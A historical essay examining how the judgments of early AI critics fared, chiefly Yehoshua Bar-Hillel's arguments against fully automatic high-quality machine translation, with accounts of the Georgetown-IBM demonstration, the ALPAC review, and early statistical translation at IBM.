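# Critics of 1960s AI optimism and how their judgments fared: Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Lighthill

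## What had AI researchers promised, and who said they were wrong?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the mid-1950s, when a few scientists, most of them American, began writing computer programs for tasks that had previously required a human mind, such as proving theorems, playing chess and translating. Some leading researchers publicly predicted that machines would match or beat people at these tasks within about a decade, and a few expected machines to do nearly everything the mind does within a generation. Three critics became famous for disputing such forecasts. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized the hopes for machine translation in 1960, Hubert Dreyfus criticized those for AI as a whole in 1965, and James Lighthill assessed the field for a British research council in 1973. Whether they were right depends a good deal on exactly what the optimists had promised.

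### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

The first promise to reach the general public concerned translation. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists and government officials. Linguists at Georgetown University had supplied the vocabulary and grammar. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." As Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system had a vocabulary of 250 items (stems and endings counted separately) and six rules of grammar, and most of the sentences were very short statements about organic chemistry.

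IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), explains how the rules worked. The Russian word *nauka* means "science", and *o* can mean either "about" or "of". The linguists attached the number 242 to *nauka* and 141 to *o* in the machine's glossary. Whenever the program came to a 141, it looked back for a 241 or a 242. A 241 selected "about" and a 242 selected "of", so the machine printed "science of" for *nauka o*. People had worked out every such step beforehand. The linguists had even tried the instructions on officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials arrived at the right English by following them by hand.

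For that trial, the linguists wrote the Russian sentences first and then worked out which tags would produce a correct translation. The demonstration therefore proved that a computer could carry out translation rules. It gave almost no information about how well the same six rules, or six hundred, would work on a sentence that nobody had prepared for.

Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who led the project, compared the event to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew, and said that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and take out an English one. But he also predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages. According to Hutchins, he told reporters that about 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special-purpose translating machine within three to five years.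 On the front page of the *New York Times*, Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported the tiny vocabulary and added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words a machine could store. That was fair as far as storage went, but it didn't address whether storage was the difficulty. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next ten years.

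### The forecasts of Simon and Minsky

The best-known forecasts for AI in general come from an after-dinner speech that Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with his colleague Allen Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The two men were among the founders of AI. Their audience used mathematics to help run factories and offices. Simon told them that their methods had so far worked only on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are not of this kind, but Simon said computers were now beginning to handle those too.

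He then made four predictions, all to come true within ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints along with much of the speech:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value.
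4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

Only the chess prediction has a plain test. The others depend on what counts as an "important" theorem, which critics one asks, and how loosely one reads "qualitative statements". Simon also made a broader prediction, for which he gave no date, that in a "visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

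Simon had little evidence in 1957, and he warned his listeners that there were still very few successful programs of this sort. He could point to a program that learned to tell a printed O from an A, one that played a fair game of checkers (draughts), a computer in Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina, and a theorem prover that he and Newell had built with the programmer J. C. Shaw. He had less to show in chess. A program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board, and another, on an IBM 704, had just played two games on a full board that Newell, Shaw and Simon judged to be of passable amateur standard. A year after the speech, as Dreyfus records, the three men wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the power still missing.

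Broader forecasts followed in the 1960s, and people often repeat them out of context. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the originals of many early predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that some had been exaggerated when repeated. One was Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do." It is often dated 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. He also notes that Simon went on to list work that people would keep, including some manual jobs on rough ground and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant a machine of fully human ability.

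The passage seems to support a stronger reading than that. Simon introduced his list with the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage, under which each party does the work it is *relatively* best at, even if the other party could do all of it. People could therefore still be doing the rough manual work in 1980 even though machines were able to do it. The context softens the forecast about jobs, but the forecast about what machines would be capable of stands more or less as people quote it.

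Marvin Minsky, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and another founder of the field, made predictions that were vaguer about dates but at least as sweeping. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In his textbook *Computation* (1967), he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that means the 1990s. In the preface he also wrote, without giving a date, that "There is no reason to suppose machines have any limitations not shared by man."

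An even bolder quotation is too unreliable to count. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists enough errors in the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald", to make the denial easy to believe.

Most researchers published no forecasts, so it is hard to tell how far the rest of the field agreed with Simon and Minsky. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Twenty-seven percent expected machines at the level of an adult human within twenty years, and 42% put them more than fifty years away. Some of the early confidence had faded by then, so the figures may understate the optimism of 1960. Still, they suggest that the field was divided and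 that the famous forecasts came from its more optimistic members.

### Rules, search and the combinatorial explosion

Nearly all the programs behind these forecasts belonged to what is now called symbolic AI, in which people write the rules and facts a program uses. The Georgetown glossary consisted entirely of such handwritten entries. In chess or theorem proving, the rules only determine which steps are allowed, so the program must also search for a good one. A chess program lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply, building a branching tree of possible games. It stops at some depth and scores each position reached there, for instance by counting the pieces on each side. It then works back to the move that leads to the best score it can secure against good replies.

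The trouble is the size of the tree. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. Looking one move ahead means examining 35 lines of play, and looking two ahead, one move by each side, means 35 × 35 = 1,225. Four moves ahead, two by each player, the number is

35^4 = 1,500,625

or roughly 1.5 million lines. Eight moves ahead it is 35^8, more than two million million. Suppose a machine could examine a thousand lines a second. It would need 25 minutes for the four-move search and about 71 years for the eight-move one. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. A faster computer does little against it, since a machine 35 times as fast sees exactly one move further in the same time.

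Newell and Simon's answer was the heuristic, a rule of thumb by which a program examines only the more promising possibilities. If a heuristic cuts the 35 moves in each position down to the five most promising, a four-move search has 5^4 = 625 lines and an eight-move search has 390,625, which is manageable. But a program that discards every move that loses a piece, though much faster, will miss every sound sacrifice. The number of lines also still grows exponentially, though with a smaller base, so the search becomes unmanageable at a greater depth. Success depends on whether programmers can find heuristics that discard nearly all the bad moves and hardly any of the good ones, and whether they can do so again for every new kind of problem.

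In the 1950s there were grounds for hope. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist used heuristically guided trial and error to prove 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for a step that would reduce it. It solved the puzzle of the missionaries and the cannibals, who must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The program's name reflected its makers' hope that one set of heuristics would work for many subjects.

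Heuristics were not always the best tool, however. Dreyfus notes that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without using heuristics. Elementary logic allows a systematic procedure of that kind, but nobody had one that could play master chess in a reasonable time, and nobody knew what one for translating a novel would look like.

### The three critics

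Of the three critics, Bar-Hillel was the insider. Hutchins describes Bar-Hillel's 1951 post at MIT as the first appointment of a machine translation researcher anywhere. Bar-Hillel convened the field's first conference in 1952, although by his own account he never wrote a translation program. In 1960 he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach.

Dreyfus was a philosopher, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classes him as an outsider to AI. But his 1965 attack appeared as a paper from the RAND Corporation, the Californian research institute where Newell, Shaw and Simon had done part of their work.

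Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, was also an outsider. *What is science for?* notes that his 1952 paper launched aeroacoustics, the study of sound produced by moving air. His 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, begins by explaining that he wrote it because Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research funding and wanted a general view of the field.

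### Timing, method and limits

A critic who says that computers cannot do something may mean any of three things. A doctor in 1965, for example, might watch a program name an illness from a list of symptoms and be unimpressed.

- **A claim about timing** says that something will not happen by a certain date or in the near future. The doctor might say: "No program will diagnose as well as a family doctor before 1985."
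- **A claim about method** says that a particular approach will not reach the goal, whatever other approaches may do: "No program that works from rules which doctors write down will ever diagnose as well as a family doctor."
- **A claim about limits** says that no digital computer could ever do the thing: "No computer, however anyone programs it, could diagnose as well as a family doctor."

Armstrong and colleagues classify predictions about AI in a partly similar way. They separate dated forecasts from plans, which are claims that a given approach will succeed, and they group claims of impossibility with general remarks about the field in another class.

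Different evidence bears on each claim. If no such program exists when 1985 arrives, the doctor was right about timing, even if one appears in 1986. The claim about method is wrong only if written rules do the job, so a machine that succeeds in some other way, such as by learning from a million case records, doesn't refute it. This claim can be hard to judge, because people may disagree about whether a new program still uses the old approach. A single success by any digital computer would refute the claim about limits, but no number of failures can prove it, so whoever makes it needs an argument from principle.

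The optimists' statements divide in the same way. Simon's prediction of a chess champion within ten years is about timing, the "moderate extrapolation" of 1958 is about method, and Minsky's sentence on the limitations of machines is about limits. The same person can be badly wrong about one of these and right about another. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, so anyone who doubted Simon's date was right, but anyone who said it would never happen was wrong.

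## Why did Bar-Hillel think high-quality machine translation was out of reach?

In October and November 1958, Bar-Hillel visited almost every large machine translation group in the United States. In June 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on the subject. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the worldwide effort was equivalent to 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost three million dollars a year. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, surveyed what researchers had achieved and concluded that many of them were working towards the wrong goal.

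Fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) meant machine translation as good as a qualified human's, with no human editing. Bar-Hillel thought early success had misled people into believing this goal was close. Programs had soon produced output that an expert could make good sense of, but researchers had solved the easiest problems first, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

One group at Georgetown, led by Ariadne Lukjanow, claimed to have a method for translating Russian chemistry papers. It sorted Russian words into some 300 classes of meaning and used the classes to choose between translations. Bar-Hillel didn't believe the claim. The group's recent demonstration, like the one in 1954, had relied mostly on material the linguists had prepared beforehand. When they gave the machine a text they had only partly prepared, the output was far from high quality and sometimes ungrammatical.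 Bar-Hillel had not attended, and relied on someone who had compared the output with the Russian. He predicted that once the group published its method, anyone who took the trouble could find, within a week, a sentence that defeated it. His confidence came from an argument that he thought applied to every program of this kind.

### The box and the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the survey, based the argument on a short example. A boy called Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that *pen* has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. French uses *plume* for the first and *parc* for the second, so anyone translating into French has to choose. Every competent reader chooses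 the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same, except by some arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

Bar-Hillel first wrote up the example for a conference in Paris, in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959). He challenged the experts in the audience to show where he was wrong or stop talking about fully automatic high-quality translation. Dreyfus later borrowed the example for his own attack on AI.

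Most of those experts expected the surrounding words to settle such questions. The idea went back to Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver reasoned that an ambiguous word becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side of it, since someone who has read the whole book is in no doubt about its meaning. Bar-Hillel (1951) had himself reported some evidence for this in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*. He cited a RAND study by Abraham Kaplan, which found that two words on each side removed, on average, nearly all the ambiguity that context could remove.

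In the appendix, Bar-Hillel replied that Weaver's reasoning holds only for an intelligent reader. Reading the whole book helps such a reader, who interprets the words using what they already know about the world. To understand Little John's story, the reader has to know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen. The story doesn't mention this, and a longer story probably wouldn't either, since writers leave out what every reader knows. So a program could store the entire book and still not have the information it needed.

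Because the story contains the words "little" and "toy", a program might pick the playpen simply by associating those words with children. Bar-Hillel mentions a better example almost in passing. The pen is a writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand" but an enclosure in "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that chose meanings by topic would connect ink with writing and translate "pen" as *plume* both times. To get both right, it would have to work out which object is inside the other and use information about their sizes.

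### The universal encyclopedia

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first asked why the machine couldn't be given the missing knowledge. He answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all.

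The chairs are an odd choice of example, because they show how little a machine would have to store. The number 8 and a rule for comparing numbers are enough to produce every fact on the list, and comparing numbers is something computers do very well. The same goes for the pen. If a program stored a typical length for each of 10,000 kinds of object, it could work out which is longer for any of

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

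pairs. The infinity of facts is therefore no obstacle in itself. Bar-Hillel came close to admitting this. He wrote that one could envisage a machine making the same inferences, but that nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them in the circumstances in which an intelligent person would.

This is a much better objection. A program with 10,000 lengths in its memory would still have to detect that length, not price or weight, is what matters in this sentence. It would also have to set the usual lengths aside in a fairy tale about a giant's pen. The next ambiguity might have nothing to do with length, and then a table of lengths wouldn't help. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, an article for the *Times Literary Supplement*, Bar-Hillel (1962) gave the example "slow neutrons and protons", which can mean that both are slow or only the neutrons. A physicist can usually tell which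 is meant from the subject under discussion.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary texts contain words and phrases that are ambiguous in isolation but clear to any competent reader.
2. Readers settle some of these ambiguities with knowledge that the text doesn't contain.
3. Computers lack this knowledge, and nobody can supply it.
4. A machine that gets such sentences wrong is not as good as a qualified translator, so a person must edit its output.

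The first two steps are hard to dispute, since one good example is enough to establish them. The third assumes that people would have to write the facts in by hand. That was a natural assumption in 1960, when linguists and programmers supplied nearly everything in a translation program. But Bar-Hillel showed only that the size of a playpen is missing from the story about Little John, not from everything else people have written. Thousands of other texts mention toys and toddlers in one sort of pen, and ink in the other, which is indirect evidence about what fits in each. If a program could extract that evidence, nobody would have to write the encyclopedia. To rule this out, Bar-Hillel needed a separate argument against machines that learn, which he didn't give in 1960.

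The fourth step has a different weakness. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he insisted that if they occur even sometimes, unedited machine translation can't be called human quality. Yet in the main text of the survey, he noted that qualified translators make mistakes too, including some that a machine would avoid, and said that he was "comparing averages only". If averages are what count, an occasional mistake over a pen proves little, because a machine could make up for it by never skipping a line. The pen example identifies a kind of mistake that people don't make, but how much it matters depends on how often such sentences occur.

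Some later researchers accepted most of Bar-Hillel's argument but kept working on machine translation. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, wrote that his group in New Mexico agreed that nobody could build a complete database of world knowledge, but believed that an incomplete one would still be useful. This is a fair reply if the aim is useful translation, but less convincing if the aim is to match a qualified translator, because readers would notice the gaps.

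### Eighty-one versions of one sentence

Bar-Hillel couldn't say how common sentences like the pen example were, but he roughly estimated ambiguity in general. If each word in a 20-word sentence from a Russian scientific article has two possible English renderings, the sentence has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible English versions, not counting differences in word order. He used that figure in 1959. In 1960 he reduced it to a few tens of thousands by assuming that seven or eight of the words have only one rendering.

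Now suppose that linguists write rules that settle 16 of the 20 words and leave four words with three renderings each. The number of versions falls to

3^4 = 81

Even after more than 99% of the possible translations have been eliminated, four ambiguous words with three renderings each leave 81 versions. The machine has to print one, and if only one is right, a random choice will succeed once in 81 times. Bar-Hillel thought even this was too generous. He estimated that no existing method could get below five or six ambiguous words without seriously endangering the quality of the output, which would leave 243 or 729 versions.

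The fall from a million to 81 is misleading because every settled word, however easy, divides the total by two or three. The easy words account for most of the fall, and the hard ones remain. Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a name he took from a 1955 paper by William Bull and two colleagues. People who have done 80% of a job tend to assume that the remaining 20% will take a quarter of the effort they have already spent. He expected it to take many times that effort, with the last few percent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". He had no measurements to support either statement and relied on his judgment, having just visited most of the field.

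### Statistics and smooth mistakes

A program left with 81 versions might print the most likely one. Bar-Hillel had considered a similar approach in 1951. He wrote that a machine could remove ambiguity by itself only if it had either a "learning" organ or the relative frequencies of all sequences of two words, three words and so on. German would probably have billions of word pairs alone, and nobody had data on how often such sequences occurred.

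By 1960 Bar-Hillel objected to choosing translations by frequency, even if somebody could collect the numbers. He wrote that a machine should never decide "on purely frequential reasons even if these frequencies can be relied upon". He was worried about the kind of mistake this would cause. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) had given the example of the German word *Rinde*, which can mean "bark", "rind" or "crust" but means "cortex" in a paper on brain surgery. A program that always prints "cortex" in such papers will be right almost every time. If a surgeon mentions the bark of a tree, the translation will be grammatical but wrong, and an editor who can't read German may have no reason to suspect it, because people are less likely to look for exceptions to a more reliable rule.

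Some groups had given up on perfection and proposed to print a smooth, complete translation that would be right "95%" of the time (a figure Bar-Hillel explained was a slogan, not a measurement). He called this low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise", and warned that people might act on a mistranslation they had no means of detecting. He wanted the program to print several alternatives or broken grammar wherever it could not settle the meaning, so that readers would know they could trust a single, grammatical version. This objection doesn't depend on the pen argument, because it would apply to any program that produced fluent text with occasional errors, even one with an encyclopedia.

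He also thought that the statistical work of his day was a poor use of time. Researchers at RAND studied a sample of about 30,000 words of Russian, wrote a dictionary and rules from it, tested them on a second sample, corrected them and moved on to a third. The machine itself learned nothing from the text. Bar-Hillel pointed out that existing grammars and dictionaries already rested on far more text than RAND's samples, and he thought the quickest way to test a rule was to invent a sentence that would break it. Researchers who shared RAND's approach replied in a report that invented counterexamples didn't impress them unless they turned up in real texts. The pen sentence is an invented counterexample, so the two sides were disputing whether his favourite kind of evidence should count.

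### A machine and an editor

From 1951 on, Bar-Hillel argued for machine translation with post-editing, in which the machine looks up the words and analyses the grammar, and a person then corrects the result. The editor has to know the subject and the target language, but not the original language. This made the method attractive, because there were plenty of English-speaking chemists and very few who could read Russian.

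In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) printed what a mechanical dictionary might produce for a German sentence about microscopes, with the possible English words in columns. Leaving the prepositions aside, these words could be combined in some 50,000 ways. He invited readers to write down a translation before checking the German, and expected most of them to come close. Someone who understands what the sentence is about is hardly hindered by a number of combinations that would defeat a machine.

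In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel forecast that with a concentrated effort it should be possible to set up translation centres within three to five years that could compete with human translators on cost after a short period of subsidy. His own figures left only a small margin. Translation from Russian cost between one and three cents a word. He doubted that editing could soon cost less than half as much as translating, and typing the Russian text into the machine might cost another half a cent. For a two-cent translation, that would leave half a cent per word for everything else. He therefore thought it important to develop a machine that could read print, which might cut the cost of input to a tenth.

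This claim was about timing, like those of the people he criticized, and he soon abandoned it. In April 1962, Bar-Hillel wrote that no combination of machine and editor was economically feasible, and that none was likely to be soon unless researchers gave such combinations much more thought. He blamed the researchers for preferring the more exciting problem of full automation.

The same article includes a calculation meant to show that unedited machine translation saved no money. A human translator charges £2 for a page, and a machine costs about the same. A hundred scientists read the page, and their time is worth £1 an hour. The human version takes each of them six minutes, or ten hours in all, which costs £10. The machine version is harder to follow and takes each of them twelve minutes, which costs £20. The totals are £12 and £22, so the human translation is £10 cheaper, and it would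 still be cheaper if the machine were free.

The result depends on there being a hundred readers, though. Each reader of the machine version wastes six minutes, worth £0.10, and a free machine saves £2, so the human translation is cheaper only if more than 20 people read the page. For an article that three people want to read, a free machine would be the better choice despite its clumsy English. Bar-Hillel had accepted in 1960 that lower quality would do in very many situations.

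### Did he mean "never"?

It is unclear whether Bar-Hillel thought fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was impossible or only out of reach for the time being. He opened the appendix by saying that FAHQT would not come true "in the foreseeable future". But in the main text he said that the appendix came close to a full demonstration that FAHQT was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". His phrase about no "imaginable" program also implies a permanent limit. In his conclusion, however, he wrote only that nobody at present knew how to build machines with the necessary knowledge.

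His argument supports the weaker version. Its crucial premise is that nobody had a serious proposal for giving a machine knowledge of the world and getting it to use that knowledge sensibly. This was a good reason to expect no success in the next few years, but it doesn't prove that nobody would ever find a way.

A third version of Bar-Hillel's claim, in his remarks on the group at MIT, concerns method. The group still aimed at fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), and he expected that it would have to turn to machines that learn, because he did not believe that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would ever translate consistently well. At the end of the survey he mentioned that learning machines might bring a breakthrough, but said that he had left this possibility aside. The word "altogether" is therefore too strong unless it covers learning machines,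 in which case he owed his readers an argument about them. His claim is most defensible if it means that no machine working only from rules and facts that people had written for it would ever translate as well as a qualified person.

### From learning machines to the "dead end"

This reading also fits what Bar-Hillel had said for most of the 1950s. In 1953, he wrote that fully automatic translation of high accuracy seemed out of the question in the near future. He thought it would take storage for trillions of bits, programming techniques that let a machine improve by learning, or some combination of the two. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card. In 1954, he described the restriction to machines that don't learn as "temporary". Even the 1959 Paris paper listed machines that learn to translate among the basic problems worth working on.

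Bar-Hillel hardened his position twice in 1962. In his April article, he stated that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts, but he still called speculation about learning machines "premature" at best. In July, he told a summer school in Venice that translation by learning machines was "still-born" (Bar-Hillel, 1962, *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*).

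Bar-Hillel argued that a good translator needs a command of both languages, general background knowledge, expertise in the subject and intelligence. He had once hoped that formal clues in a text might make up for a machine's lack of knowledge and understanding, but ten years of work had disappointed him. He also looked at what learning programs had done. The best known played checkers, but its inventor had supplied the legal moves and a good set of strategies, and training only changed how the program ranked the strategies. A machine learning a language would have to discover the rules for itself. Perceptrons, an early kind of neural network (a program or device whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights adjusted by training on examples), had learned to recognize simple patterns. Bar-Hillel thought it would be "disastrous" to extrapolate from such achievements to translation. Some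 people hoped that computers would work out a grammar from large amounts of text by induction, but he called "induction" a magic word, since all attempts to formalize it had failed.

Bar-Hillel thought children could learn grammar because evolution had given their brains a special structure for language. By the age of four or five, a child has almost completely mastered the grammar of its language after hearing and speaking no more than a few hundred thousand utterances. Scientists knew next to nothing about the structure that made this possible, so he concluded that engineers should forget about teaching a computer grammar until they could build one that started out like a newborn infant.

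This was his most substantial argument against learning machines, but it proves less than he thought. If children need an inborn structure to learn from so few sentences, then a machine without that structure probably can't learn from so few. The argument doesn't apply to a machine that trains on a thousand or a million times as many. His descriptions of the checkers program and the perceptron were fair, but they covered only the state of the art in 1962. He restricted his conclusion to learning machines "as we know them today or foresee them according to known principles", though the lecture's title, "Why Machines Won't Learn to Translate Well", omits that restriction.

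In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* (1971), Bar-Hillel admitted that he had been using "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". A translation that is useless to one reader may be good enough for another, or for the same reader on a different day. He thought the user should judge the quality and decide how much of it to give up for speed. This view undercuts the fourth step of the pen argument, because a translation with an occasional mistake of that kind may still be high quality for the person who asked for it. It also makes FAHQT harder to test, since there is no longer a single standard for a machine to meet.

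He remained pessimistic that machines could match a good human translator in general. He wrote that this ideal had led to a "dead end" and that researchers should look into machines that help translators, people who help machines, and low-quality automatic translation. He now argued that a machine would need more than facts about boxes and pens. It would also have to understand who had written a text, for whom, and what the writer expected those readers to know already. Linguists had no adequate theory of these things and were unlikely to produce one soon. As in 1960, he assumed that people would have to work all this out before a machine could use it.

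## Was Bar-Hillel right about translation?

For about thirty years after 1960, little happened in machine translation to suggest that Bar-Hillel was wrong. The American agencies that funded much of the research were the first to review its progress officially. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation.

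### The ALPAC review

John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who later attacked speech recognition research as well, chaired the committee. Its members included the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp and the computer scientist Alan Perlis. David Hays of RAND and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard had both worked on machine translation.

The committee looked at the market first. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) records that government agencies paid between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words, and that some translators were willing to work for $6. The country spent about $22 million a year on translation, and fewer than 5,000 people did the work, many of them part-time. There was no shortage of translators, so the committee was puzzled that anyone wanted to spend large sums on mechanizing their trade. These findings were an argument against paying for machine translation even if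 it worked.

The committee also concluded that machine translation, which it defined as translation without human editing, didn't work. It found that nobody had yet translated general scientific writing by machine in this sense, and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". The Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but had to resort to post-editing. The edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The Air Force's machine system, which also relied on editors, needed 109 days for an average document. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, or 78 days for a 10,000-word document. The Air Force system's delays came from documents waiting in queues for editing and production, not from the machine itself.

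ALPAC also reported a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. Readers received the same Russian documents translated by machine without editing, by machine with post-editing, or by humans. The results below are relative to the human translations.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
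| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing the machine translations restored most of the lost accuracy, but in the earth sciences it barely improved comprehension. These results are evidence against full automation and also against Bar-Hillel's recommendation that machines and human editors work together.

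One of Bar-Hillel's remedies also seems to have been unpleasant to use. He had wanted programs to print several alternatives when they couldn't settle on one meaning. One system that ALPAC sampled did this for a Russian article on space biology, and its list of seeds included wheat, peas and "onion/bow", because the Russian word *luk* means both. Any reader could easily choose the right word there, but the system printed alternatives every few words, even for prepositions, and the committee found them bothersome.

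According to a summary by the translation company Pangeanic, the committee found that human translation was cheaper than machine translation for documents with more than 20 readers. Bar-Hillel's 1962 figures imply the same threshold.

The review badly hurt machine translation research. Some scientists feared that it would also end support for computational linguistics in general, so Pierce added a recommendation to spend $2.5 to $3 million a year on that discipline. Hutchins (1996) points out that most funded research on language processing at the time was aimed at full-scale machine translation, so the fear was reasonable. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects, including Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. Research didn't stop immediately, however. Pangeanic mentions a project at Wayne State University that continued.

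ALPAC's finding agrees with Bar-Hillel's claim about timing. The phrase "immediate prospect" leaves open whether machines would ever translate well.

### A second opinion from Texas

The US Air Force was not ready to give up, and paid the University of Texas to find out whether fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was feasible. Twenty consultants took part, and Bar-Hillel contributed the paper in which he softened his definition of "high quality". In their final report, *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1971), Lehmann and Stachowitz concluded that the remaining problem was language, and that computers and programming were no longer serious obstacles. A few years earlier, their own machine had run all night to translate a few sentences.

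They illustrated it with "He is easy to please" and "He is eager to please". The sentences look alike, but in the first somebody pleases him, and in the second he does the pleasing. They wanted linguists to write rules that would recover this underlying structure, along with a dictionary precise enough to show which rules applied to "easy" and which to "eager". They recommended funding, arguing that quality translations were achievable in the near future.

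The linguist John Lyons, one of the participants, disagreed. In *The Feasibility of High Quality Machine Translation*, he saw no reason to be more optimistic than Bar-Hillel had been about a system that accepted every kind of text and never failed. He thought recent progress in the theory of meaning was almost irrelevant to translation programs. He allowed that a less accurate system for scientific texts might be possible, and he argued that any workable system would have to restrict the style and content of the texts it accepted.

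Lyons's forecast turned out to be more accurate. A linguist can record the difference between "easy" and "eager" in a dictionary because it is a fact about English. But in Bar-Hillel's example, the only clue to whether "pen" means a playpen or a fountain pen is how big boxes are, and better grammar doesn't help with that.

Météo, the most successful rule-based system of the 1970s, matched Lyons's advice, though its makers may not have read it. Developed at the University of Montreal, it began translating Canadian weather bulletins from English into French in 1977. The bulletins used a small vocabulary and a few kinds of sentence, and the program passed anything it could not analyse to a human translator. Systran, a general-purpose system that grew out of the work at Georgetown, went into service with the US Air Force in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. Its users either accepted rough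 output or had someone correct it. Machines translated well without help on one very narrow subject and needed editors almost everywhere else, much as Bar-Hillel had expected in 1960.

### Translation by counting

Around 1990, a group at IBM tried the approach that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. Peter Brown and his colleagues had no linguists write rules. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from them how often each word corresponded to each word in the other language. To translate a sentence s, the program looked for the sentence t in the other language that maximized

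P(t) × P(s | t)

Here P(t) is the probability that someone would write t, which the program estimated from short sequences of words. P(s | t) is the probability that translating t gives s. In 1990, Brown and his colleagues reported a test with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, in which 35 of 73 translations were acceptable.

The pen example shows what such a program lacked. Suppose it has to choose between *plume* (writing pen) and *parc* (playpen, but also "park"). With invented numbers, let P(pen | *plume*) be 0.9 and P(pen | *parc*) be 0.05, since *parc* usually corresponds to "park". Suppose also that *dans le parc* is 20 times as common in French as *dans la plume*. The scores are then

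*plume*: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
*parc*: 0.05 × 20 = 1.0

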